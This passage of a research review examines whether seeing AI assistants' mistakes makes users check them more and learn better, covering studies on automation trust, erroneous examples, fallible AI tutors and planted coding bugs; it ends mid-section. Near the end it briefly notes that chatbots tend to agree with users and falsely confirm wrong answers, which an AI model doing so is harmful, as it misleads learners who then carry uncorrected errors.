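Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports the idea that seeing automation fail makes people check it more carefully. About half of the 450 participants were told after each question whether their answer was right, and also earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people who had neither feedback nor a bonus. Because the feedback and the money came together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Money alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't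 know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Even with both feedback and a bonus, Shaw and Nave's participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who did well on a short intelligence test followed them less often. Across all three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found that, of the traits on one questionnaire, low enjoyment of such thinking was most clearly related to being open to persuasion.

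### Teaching people where a model fails

Designers could tell users in advance which questions a model tends to get wrong. This is more specific than a general warning but less vivid than seeing the model fail. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested this on people answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Those who had learned the model's weak spots did not answer more questions correctly.

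In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that the earlier team had measured the wrong thing. A person may realise that the model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question, so a successful lesson may not raise their score. The researchers therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen people got better at anticipating its failures.

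This is weak evidence, since the experiment had no control group and used the same questions both times. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers had gone badly. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. The Berlin students had the opposite problem, applying what they had learned too narrowly.

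The approach also helps less as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. Someone who had memorised that type would have had no warning of the rest of GPT-4o's errors. Both models are long out of date, and a user would have to learn a new list for each successor.

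### Do people give up on a system that makes mistakes?

Showing users an assistant's errors may drive them away from a useful tool. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as showing that people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser. If chatbot users behave like this, exposing errors could leave them worse off, because they would reject good answers along with bad ones. However, Shaw and Nave cite work by Logg and colleagues in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks.

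The Berlin experiments can't settle this, because the students couldn't switch the aid off. Anthis and colleagues tested it more directly with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written descriptions. Participants first watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

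The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just watched, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. That is a drop of 20 cents from the lowest error rate to the highest, while bids fell by only 6. Low bids are not necessarily a mistake, because participants had to write their own descriptions and may have expected to do worse than the examples, and many people dislike gambling. Still, an average bid of 21 cents for a tool that had just failed half the time suggests that people did not abandon it because of its errors.

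The experiment doesn't rule out algorithm aversion, because every participant saw at least one error. Most of the aversion might come from the first error, and only a group that had watched ten successes could have shown that. Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, but the difference was small (23 against 25 cents) and could be chance.

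Shaw and Nave's third experiment is more encouraging still, because participants with feedback and a bonus became more selective, not just more suspicious. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers twice as often as the other participants did, and followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent). These rates cover only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot, so they leave out anyone who stopped using it entirely. But the group as a whole also got more questions right when the chatbot had the correct answer (81.0 against 68.5 per cent), so if some people did stop using it, that did not cancel the gains.

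### More checking, but not necessarily more skill

All of these researchers measured how people check or rely on a system, and none tested whether seeing errors made people better at the task. Anthis and colleagues recorded bids, and Stringham and colleagues recorded predictions about a model. In the 2010 Berlin experiment, the program stopped once a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, so no student went on to diagnose faults without the aid. The students had learned to diagnose faults by hand before they saw the aid, so the failures gave them a reason to use a skill that a beginner would not have.

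Two results come closer to measuring unaided performance. Shaw and Nave gave every participant in their third experiment one question without the chatbot, and 64.2 per cent of those with feedback and a bonus got it right, compared with 42.4 per cent of the others. The first group may have learned to distrust their first thought, but they may also have tried harder for the bonus. In another Berlin experiment, Manzey and colleagues had people go back to manual work, and the people who had trouble were those whose aid had done the most for them. That experiment compared aids that did different amounts of the work, but it did not test whether seeing an aid fail would have helped.

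Checking might still teach people something, and *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) offers a model of how checking AI output could affect what they retain. A student who compares a diagnosis with the nitrogen flow is practising part of diagnosing faults, but one who opens the same reading and can't say a moment later what it showed is probably learning very little.

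## Do people learn from mistakes made by someone else?

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI seemed to learn from errors they had made and fixed themselves. An assistant that exposes its errors shows users mistakes they didn't make. Psychologists have good evidence that people learn from their own errors, as long as they then find out the right answer. People learn less reliably from the errors of others, though having to explain the mistake or reading an explanation of it seems to help.

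### Guessing wrong, then hearing the answer

Suppose a student has to learn the word pair "tide–beach". The student could read the pair, or could see only "tide", guess "wave", and then read the right answer. *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning* (Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia, 2021) reviews many experiments in which people remembered the answer better later if they had first guessed wrong than if they had only read it. This happened with facts, texts and definitions as well as word pairs. The correction has to include the right answer, since being told only that they were wrong doesn't help people. Guessing wrong also helps more than giving no answer.

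People correct confident errors more readily than hesitant ones, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. A student who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely to remember Canberra after a correction than one who was only guessing. One explanation is that the confident student is surprised and pays more attention to the right answer. Brain scans are consistent with this explanation, since areas associated with surprise and error detection are more active after confident errors. In a review of research on learning from errors, Metcalfe (2017) considers it crucial to give corrective feedback that includes an analysis of the reasoning behind the mistake.

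Hypercorrection, the tendency to correct errors more readily when we were confident in them, might help people who trust a chatbot too much. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident with a chatbot than without one, so a correction might have surprised them and been remembered. But they had accepted the chatbot's answers, and the research on hypercorrection concerns errors that people produced themselves.

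Learners are poor judges of whether errors help them learn. Mera and colleagues describe an experiment in which more people believed they learned better without errors than with them, even though they had just done better with them. User satisfaction is therefore a bad measure of whether an assistant teaches its users.

The benefit extends beyond memory tests. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a meta-analysis of training that encourages people to explore and make errors, reports a large advantage of 0.80 standard deviations on new kinds of task.

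### Failing before the lesson

Productive failure is a teaching method in which students attempt a problem they can't yet solve and get the lesson afterwards. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 pupils aged 14 and 15 in Singapore. Some classes saw how many goals three footballers had scored in each of 20 seasons and had to invent a formula to identify the most consistent player. The usual formula is the standard deviation, which the pupils had never learned. Each group of pupils came up with about six solutions, but none found the standard deviation. Their teacher then compared their attempts and explained it. In the other classes, the same teacher gave the lesson first and the footballer problem afterwards.

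The next day, the pupils who had failed first did better on questions about why the formula works and on problems that required a related idea. Both groups were about equally good at calculating a standard deviation. Kapur and Roll argue that a failed attempt makes students use what they already know and notice where it isn't enough. For example, the three footballers had the same average, so a pupil who compared averages would discover that measuring consistency requires something else.

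Whole classes followed one method or the other, so differences between the classes could have contributed to this result. But Kapur and Roll also report a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants, in which productive failure improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who failed first would outperform about 64 per cent of students who had the lesson first. Students who failed first had no such advantage in carrying out procedures. The method requires a lesson after the failed attempt, so these findings don't support leaving learners alone with their failure.

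### When somebody else gets it wrong

*Learning from one's own errors and those of others* (Metcalfe and Xu, 2017) compared the two directly. Students in groups of three heard 90 general-knowledge questions over a video call. For most questions, one randomly chosen student had to answer aloud before the experimenter gave the right answer. For the rest, the experimenter just read out the question and the answer.

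In all three experiments, each with about 30 students, students later remembered more answers to questions they had answered themselves than to questions someone else had answered. In the experiment with a test a week later, students remembered the right answer more often after their own mistake than after another student's, by 6 to 28 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). Hearing someone else answer was never reliably better than just hearing the right answer, and in one condition it was worse. The comparison of wrong answers is less secure than the overall result, because who answered each question was random but who got it wrong was not.

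A wrong answer supplied by someone else may even harm learning. Metcalfe and Xu describe an experiment by Grimaldi and Karpicke in which people guessed an answer before seeing the right one, "beach". Some guessed freely, while others had to complete a word beginning with "WA", which forced them into the wrong answer "wave". Free guesses improved memory for the right answer, but forced errors impaired it. *Can we learn from errors?*, which concerns false memories, likewise reports that people corrected errors more easily after retrieving them than after only being exposed to them.

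*Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023) tested understanding of a subject, which is harder than remembering a word such as "beach". Forty undergraduates in Singapore studied short texts on cyclones and vaccines. With one text, they rewrote every sentence so that it was wrong and then corrected it. With the other, they found and corrected errors that another student had put in on purpose, and also wrote a correct paraphrase of each sentence. They then applied what they had learned to a very different subject, such as using the idea of a vaccine to reason about forest management. Twenty-five of the 40 did better on the text in which they had made their own errors, and six did worse.

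But Wong's students had the correct text beside the faulty one, so they could find each error by comparing sentences. An assistant that leaves a struck-out line beside its correction allows a similar comparison, which may require less thought than finding a bug in a program.

The evidence on failing before a lesson is mixed. Wong cites an experiment by Kapur in which students learned more after producing wrong solutions than after evaluating those of their peers. But *Productive versus vicarious failure* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2022) found that seeing another student's attempts prepared learners for the lesson just as well as making their own. An earlier study by the same team, *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?* (2020), found that examples of failure worked better when learners saw themselves as similar to the person failing.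 Perhaps students recognise their own thinking in a classmate's attempt. If so, an AI system's failures may help them less.

### Adding fractions the wrong way

Teachers have long tried to make other people's mistakes more useful by building exercises around them. Suppose a pupil called Sam adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the numerators and then the denominators, which gives 2/5. This is a tempting mistake, since the same approach works for multiplying fractions. A teacher could turn it into an erroneous example in several ways:

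| Version | What other pupils see |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Sam wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. This is wrong. |
| Prompt to explain | Sam wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. This is wrong. What did Sam do, and why can't the answer be 2/5? |
| Mistake explained | Sam wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. This is wrong. Sam added the tops and the bottoms, but halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes. In sixths, the sum is 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. Sam's answer is smaller than the half Sam started with. |

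A pupil can read the version without a prompt in a few seconds and learn only that 2/5 is wrong. With the prompt, the pupil has to work out that the sum can't be smaller than one of its parts, or that the pieces need a common size. The explanation gives the reason, which is safer for a pupil who would never have worked it out.

Pupils can gain negative knowledge, which means knowing what not to do and, ideally, why. A pupil who has seen only correct additions may know the procedure without having ruled out Sam's. *The influence of the order and congruency* takes another account from cascade theory, in which a mistake creates an impasse that leads the learner to reflect and repair the faulty step. This can go wrong if the learner stays stuck. Cognitive load theory gives a reason to expect that of beginners, because they may already have as much in their heads as they can manage.

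People do learn from mistakes made by someone else, but the average benefit is small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers and found an average effect of g = 0.136. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, learners given erroneous examples would score about 2 points higher on average than the comparison group.

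The comparison groups studied correct examples or solved problems, so this is the benefit over another sensible way to spend the time. Alemdag and colleagues also found that learners gained more with a prompt to explain the error, or with an explanation, than with neither. This favours the two longer versions of Sam's mistake. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a large experiment that changed only the prompt.

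A systematic review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reached a similar conclusion. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, the benefit depends strongly on the prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task, and the learner's prior knowledge. The summary advises teachers not to overwhelm novices and to consider moving towards error analysis as students gain expertise. This is a problem for teaching beginners through an AI assistant's mistakes, because beginners need the most help to see what went wrong.

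Some experiments find no benefit. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues had undergraduates practise fractions with tutoring software, either with ordinary problems alone or with erroneous examples to correct as well. Both groups improved, but neither did significantly better, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that the erroneous examples made no difference. Undergraduates have studied fractions before, so perhaps any practice would have reminded them of the rules. *Example-Based Learning in Software Engineering Education* (2025) reports that Griffin (2019) found that bugs planted in Python exercises did not hinder learning, but this is not evidence that they helped.

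### Does this apply to an AI system's mistakes?

Sam's mistake is useful because a teacher chose it. *Learning from errors?*, a study of medical students learning statistics, describes an erroneous example as a common, well-documented misconception presented with prompts and the correct solution. Finding such a misconception takes work. For *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), researchers teaching people how a robot makes decisions reviewed earlier learners' wrong answers to each test question and used one as the example if it made up the majority. *Example-Based Learning in Software Engineering Education* also lists the time it takes to create erroneous examples as a drawback.

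Nobody selects an assistant's natural errors in this way. A model that never makes Sam's mistake with fractions may still call a library function that doesn't exist. A programmer who discovers this learns the useful habit of looking functions up, but doesn't learn why a loop should stop at `rows - 1`.

Natural errors also come without a warning, whereas even the shortest version of Sam's mistake includes the words "This is wrong." If a teacher removed those words, a pupil who already adds fractions like Sam would take the example as confirmation, and an AI tutor's faulty feedback could mislead learners in the same way. Planted errors avoid much of this problem because a teacher can choose the mistake, announce it and explain it afterwards, but the learner still has to learn from somebody else's error.

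*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) compared solving exercises with grading ChatGPT's answers to them, among 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. On each of the first three homework assignments, half of the students solved the hardest exercise themselves. The other half gave it to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and graded the answer, explaining any serious errors. The groups swapped for the last three assignments. The errors were ChatGPT's own, but the instructors had tried the exercises on it beforehand and kept those it consistently got wrong or left incomplete.

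The task in one exercise was to find the longest roller coaster that could be built from a pile of spare parts without going below ground. A correct solution starts by sorting the parts, which ChatGPT failed to do. It also often stored its intermediate results in a one-dimensional table when the problem needed two dimensions. The instructors had not chosen these errors, but the errors involved the ideas that the exercise was meant to teach, so a student who explained them had understood most of the solution. Instructors can evidently make up for not choosing the error by choosing the right problem, although they would have to search much harder for such a problem with today's models.

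Each exam included a question that required the same ideas as one of these exercises. On the final exam, students who had graded ChatGPT's answer to the related exercise averaged 5.4 points out of 15, and those who had solved it themselves averaged 5.8, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). The midterm question was so hard that more than half of each group scored zero, so its scores are of little use for comparing the groups.

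Dickey and colleagues point out that finding no difference does not prove that grading a bad answer and solving the problem are equivalent. Still, solving the problem is a demanding comparison, so it would be good news if students learned as much by grading. The experiment had no group that studied a correct solution, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's errors contributed anything to learning. The students also didn't have to correct the errors they found. Dickey and colleagues suggest that future assignments ask for the first invalid step, a case in which the algorithm fails, and a corrected version.

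## What happened when AI tutors and coding assistants gave wrong answers?

Dickey and colleagues asked their students to look for mistakes in ChatGPT's answers, so the students knew there might be some. Someone who asks an AI tutor to explain a new topic usually has no such instruction, and has to learn the material and judge the tutor at the same time. In the experiments so far, errors that learners didn't notice did real harm. Learners did much better when something showed them that an answer was wrong, but hardly any of the experiments had the comparison group needed to show that the errors themselves taught learners anything.

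### Learners who missed most of the errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 177 college students and adult learners who were learning introductory statistics online with a chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors about the lesson's topic. Participants worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot when they wanted. They could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and could report a problem using a button under every answer. They also earned a small bonus for reporting errors, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university.

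On average, learners had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting a chatbot error. They got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right when the chatbot erred, compared with 60 to 66 per cent on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

A beginner could miss such errors. Suppose a chatbot explains that the median of a set of numbers is the midpoint between the smallest and the largest. For 1, 2 and 9, this gives 5, although the median is 2. Someone who has never heard of the median knows nothing that contradicts the explanation. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which works badly for people who know little or have mistaken beliefs. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did and didn't check at all. People who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

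The errors lowered practice scores more among women and among people who knew less statistics beforehand. People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. But people who didn't report an error weren't necessarily misled by it, since someone who already understands the median can simply ignore a wrong explanation.

The errors almost certainly did damage, but the drop of more than 30 points may overstate how much less people learned. People could use the chatbot during the practice problems, so anyone who copied a wrong answer got the problem wrong, regardless of what they understood. According to the paper's abstract, undetected errors did harm learning outcomes and people's belief in their own ability. The study was also quasi-experimental, so Li and colleagues could not rely on full random assignment and used statistical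 methods to estimate the effect of the errors. The comparison group had an error-free chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether a flawed chatbot is worse than a textbook alone.

Li advises teachers to be cautious about chatbots when students first learn a concept, and perhaps to use them later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

### Students who knew the subject

People with more background can do far better. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed four physics problems to 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. Each problem came with a solution by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which picked one of the multiple-choice options and gave a brief reason. Two of the solutions were wrong. These were natural errors, which GPT-5.1 had made in most of 100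 attempts at the same question. The students had to say whether each solution was correct, without using AI:

| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics, correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 26 | 12 |

Students accepted a wrong solution only 7.9 per cent of the time, but they rejected a correct one 21.1 per cent of the time. Some of their success at catching errors therefore came from a general tendency to reject solutions. Rejecting a good solution had no consequences in the survey, but a student who was as quick to reject a tutor's answers would miss a fair number of good explanations.

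Unlike the participants in the statistics experiment, the engineering students in this survey had studied the subject, were asked to judge every solution, and weren't trying to learn from it. It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most. Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.025). Frequent use could make people less critical, but students who find physics hard may also use AI more, and four questions give little basis for ranking students' accuracy. The survey did not measure whether students knew more physics afterwards.

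### Feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 252 learners into four groups, who solved twelve mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. One group got correct feedback written by a language model, one got feedback that always contained an error, one got feedback that contained errors half the time, and one got no feedback. The errors were hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that language models produce unintentionally.

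The learners whose feedback was always correct improved more from pre-test to post-test than those who got no feedback, and so did the learners whose feedback was always wrong. Only the group that got a mix of correct and wrong feedback showed no significant advantage over the group that got none.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners given consistently wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. These learners spent significantly more time on the problems than the group without feedback, and they were more confused. If so, this may also help explain why learners given a mixture of right and wrong feedback did poorly. A learner who has caught several errors in a row can stop trusting the feedback and work things out alone. When half the feedback is right, the learner has to judge each message separately, and one who judges badly may reject correct feedback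 and accept errors.

But the result is weak evidence for this. Each lesson used the same two questions before and after the practice, whereas Trattner's test of lasting learning requires new ones. The extra time alone could also have produced the gain, in which case any confusing delay might have worked as well as false feedback. Two groups did significantly better than the no-feedback group and a third did not, but this doesn't prove that the third did worse than the other two. With around 60 people in each group, modest chance differences could produce that pattern.

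The extended abstract is inconsistent about whether learners found the wrong feedback useful. According to one sentence, the group that received only wrong feedback rated it more useful than the other feedback groups rated theirs, but according to a later one, usefulness ratings fell as errors became more frequent. The ratings therefore don't help explain the gains. Learners did rate feedback with more errors as less accurate, and those who knew more mathematics at the start were better at this.

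Wrong explanations had a less dramatic effect in another pair of experiments. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues first showed that people learned more mathematics from a language model's explanations than from seeing only the correct answers, especially if they had tried the problems themselves beforehand. They then tested explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing only the correct answers.

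This is easier to believe than the idea that false feedback is as good as true feedback, because an explanation that sets up the right equation, chooses the right method, and then multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54 is still mostly worth reading. That isn't true of an explanation that chooses the wrong method, or of a chatbot answer that gives a beginner a false definition of the median. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that certain types of error may do less harm than people had thought.

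### A physics tutor introduced as fallible

Designers could present a model to students as a fellow student who is often wrong, rather than hide its weaknesses. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Intuition to Understanding* with 165 undergraduates in an introductory physics course. They told the students that their "AI Peer", which ran on GPT-4o, could get up to 40 per cent of questions wrong and that they shouldn't treat it as an authority.

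The students first took a test modelled on the Force Concept Inventory, a set of 30 multiple-choice questions about motion and forces. The wrong options match common misconceptions, such as the belief that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. The website then prompted students to explain their reasoning on each question they had got wrong. Half the students, chosen at random, discussed each of these questions with the AI for three rounds. The others answered a quiz question about a historical figure in physics each time and discussed that instead. Everyone then took the original Force Concept Inventory, whose questions tested the same concepts in different words.

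The students who had discussed their mistakes improved from 50.7 to 73.2 per cent, and the control group from 51.5 to 62.7 per cent. Physics teachers often report such results as a normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Applying the formula to these averages gives about 46 per cent for the students who discussed their mistakes and 23 per cent for the control group. (Weijers and colleagues report 47.9 and 27.6 per cent, perhaps because they averaged differently.) The AI group did clearly better on both measures, and students had still held these misconceptions after half a semester of ordinary teaching. The analysis leaves out 24 students who failed an attention check or rushed the final test.

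Members of the control group learned which questions they had got wrong and had to explain themselves, but then talked about history. The experiment therefore shows only that discussing one's own mistakes with an AI works better than discussing something irrelevant. Weijers and colleagues would have needed a group with a more accurate AI to test whether the AI's fallibility helped, and a group that used the same AI without a warning to test whether the warning helped. They acknowledge that a more accurate AI might teach better.

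The AI was also more reliable in these conversations than the warning suggested. GPT-4o got about 41 per cent of the pre-test questions wrong when it answered them alone, but for the conversations its hidden instructions included the correct option for each question, along with the student's answer and reasoning.

Six physics graduate students read all 822 conversations and found that the AI made at least one definitely false statement in nearly 20 per cent of them. In about 11 per cent, it explained the key concept inaccurately. The students also noted statements that were true but misleading. For example, the AI might say that a sled goes in a straight line "for a moment" when it would do so for much longer.

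Each question on the first test was paired with one on the second, so Weijers and colleagues could check what happened after a bad explanation. Students did about equally well on the paired question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly, touched on it, missed it or got it wrong. Weijers and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the discussion matters more than whether the AI is correct.

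A more mundane possibility is that students could learn which answer was right even from a muddled explanation, because the AI had the correct option. There were also few bad explanations, only one person graded each conversation, and good and bad explanations weren't assigned at random. There is also little sign that the warning made students sceptical. The graders judged that students accepted the AI's explanation in 92 per cent of conversations, including 6 per cent in which they seemed to learn the concept incorrectly. Accepting most of what the AI said was reasonable given how often it was right, but the word "peer" suggests a more critical exchange.

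The second test followed straight after the conversations, so the experiment also can't show whether the misconceptions stayed away.

### A warning without any errors

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, isolated the effect of a warning much better but could not report its effect on learning. Seventh-grade pupils at a school in Tokyo used tutoring software to practise solving pairs of equations with two unknowns. A cartoon fox called Maddox offered hints and feedback. The researchers had written all of its messages in advance, and none contained an error.

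In each class, 12 randomly chosen pupils saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The other pupils saw a message asking them to carefully read what Maddox wrote. The messages appeared three times, once before each new method of solving the equations. Because both groups had a reminder to pay attention, any difference between them should come from the mention of mistakes.

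The analysis covered 252 pupils. Those who had read that Maddox could be wrong asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 in the other group (p = 0.02). Any differences between the groups in errors or time taken could easily be due to chance.

It is odd that pupils asked Maddox for more hints after learning that it was unreliable. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have doubted a message and wanted clarification, or that the warning made them less sure of their own work. Some may also have clicked through hints to avoid thinking, a familiar problem with tutoring software. A hint request counts as a check only if the pupil then tests the hint against the equations, and the records can't show whether pupils did this.

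The pupils took tests before and after, but cancelled classes kept many of them from taking the second, so Nagashima and colleagues did not report the scores. Even with those scores, the experiment would have covered only half the problem. Pupils who read that a tutor makes mistakes but never encounter one may conclude that the warning is a formality, as the Berlin students who had only heard a warning seem to have done.

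### Planting a bug in working code

Pădurean and colleagues made sure that their students met errors, and met them often. Their platform asks students in the Auckland course to describe a program in plain language and then repair whatever the AI gives them. One task was to count the negative numbers in an array, which is a list of values. It works as follows:

1. The student writes a prompt, such as a request for a function that goes through an array and counts the negative numbers.
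2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the function in C.
3. The platform runs the function against tests that the student can't see. If it fails any of them, the student gets the code as it is.
4. If the function passes, the platform sends it back to the same model with instructions to insert a realistic bug. The model returns five faulty versions. One of them might replace `count++`, which adds 1 for every negative number, with `count += 2`.
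5. The platform tests the faulty versions and picks the first that compiles but fails. Given the array 4, −1, −7, the altered function returns 4, although there are only two negative numbers.
6. The student gets the altered function, runs it, and sees a test that it failed. The student can now edit the code or write another prompt.

If none of the five versions qualifies, the student receives the correct code, which happened in about 7 per cent of exchanges. Otherwise, a better prompt doesn't get the student a working program, because the platform breaks the next correct version too. The student eventually has to read the code and repair it by hand.

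Of the 1,037 students enrolled in the course, 917 tried at least one of the five tasks. They had a week to do them at home and earned credit for solving two. When the first code they received had a planted bug, they started by editing the code 68 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a natural bug, when they more often wrote a new prompt. Their first response solved the problem 90 per cent of the time for planted bugs and 51 per cent for natural ones. The median repair changed 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

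This difference does not show that planted errors make students more willing to look at code. Students who got a planted bug had already described the task properly and needed to change only a few characters to finish, while many natural bugs came from a bad description. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks the AI to reverse part of an array when the task is to sort it, and the AI reverses it. Writing a new prompt then makes more sense than editing the code. Pădurean and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to where the bug came from. The difference was also clear in only two of the five tasks. In two others it could have been chance, and in the last there were too few planted bugs to tell.

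The students found the exercise useful. In their comments, they often mentioned practice in debugging and understanding code, and one student compared it to training for chess with puzzles. About half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. These opinions matter if students are to keep doing the exercise, but Mera and colleagues showed that learners are poor judges of what they learn from errors.

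Nobody tested the students later without the assistant, and no group did the same tasks without the planted bugs, so it is unknown whether the exercise made anyone a better programmer. Pădurean and colleagues propose such a comparison as the next step.

Even if it did, the skill would cover most of debugging but not suspecting a program that seems to work. The students had read beforehand that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the hidden tests then revealed every failure, so they only had to find and repair the fault. A programmer reviewing AI-written code at work also has to suspect code that seems to work whenever nobody has written a test for the case that fails.

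*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a university course in database design that built its weekly exercises around AI mistakes. Students had to diagnose typical failures, such as an AI-generated diagram in which one table refers to records that don't exist. They also designed a database for Santa's workshop over several weeks, criticising and revising the AI's suggestions.

The 13 students answered the same seven multiple-choice questions about databases at the start of the course and in their exams. Their average rose from 4.25 to 6.83. But they had also spent the course reading about databases, watching videos, and doing homework, which should raise scores even without AI errors. Hosseini acknowledges that the lack of a control group rules out causal conclusions, and presents the course mainly as a design that is feasible to teach, which the study does show.

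### Why the results differ

Prior knowledge probably explains part of why some learners fell for errors and others didn't. An engineering student can recompute a force, but most of the statistics learners had no independent way to check the chatbot's answers, or didn't know they had one. Yet the Auckland students were also beginners, and they fixed most of their planted bugs on the first attempt.

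The Auckland students had a failed test, so they knew that this particular program was wrong and had a case to work with. The statistics learners had a button for reporting errors and a bonus for using it, so they could easily have guessed that the chatbot made some, but they did not know which answers to doubt. Knowing only that a chatbot makes errors can make people more cautious without teaching them more. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Similarly, the modest average benefit of erroneous examples in Alemdag and colleagues' meta-analysis comes from exercises in which learners are asked to deal with a mistake, not from mistakes they fail to notice.

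If a tutor marks a pupil's correct answer as wrong, the pupil has a reason to recheck the work and may discover the tutor's mistake, whereas a pupil whose wrong answer is marked right moves on. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics courses, cites research by Li and colleagues in which this false confirmation was harder for students to detect and harmed them. This error is worrying in chatbots because they tend to agree with their users.

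It also matters whether learners end up with the right answer. In Auckland, learners could tell that their repair had worked because the program passed the tests. The physics students' AI had the answer key, which may be why its false statements did so little visible damage. Statistics learners who missed an error got no correction from the chatbot. They would have had to find it in the textbook, and people rarely look up an answer they already believe. This fits older research on guessing, which found that a wrong guess helps only if the right answer follows.

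Learners whose mathematics feedback was always wrong still gained more than people who had no feedback, which is hard to explain because they could not rely on the feedback for a correction. Perhaps the errors in every message were enough to signal a problem, and the learners then worked out the answers themselves. Perhaps many of the messages were mostly right, like the explanations with arithmetic slips that Kumar and colleagues tested. Or the gain may not extend beyond questions that the learners had already seen. Distinguishing these possibilities would require an experiment that shows beginners the same errors with and without a signal, and with and without a correction, and later tests them alone on new problems.

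## Could a less reliable assistant be a better teacher?

In *Verification Learning Theory* (October 2026), Trattner proposes that an assistant that is always right can teach people less than one they know makes mistakes, even if they read a correct explanation after every answer. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. The paper contains equations and computer simulations but no data from human learners.

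The argument is that people check an assistant less when they think it is more reliable, and that they build lasting skill mainly by checking its work themselves. Even checks they get wrong build skill, because the explanation then corrects their mistake. The assistant's errors matter only because they give people a reason to check.

### Answers that people can copy

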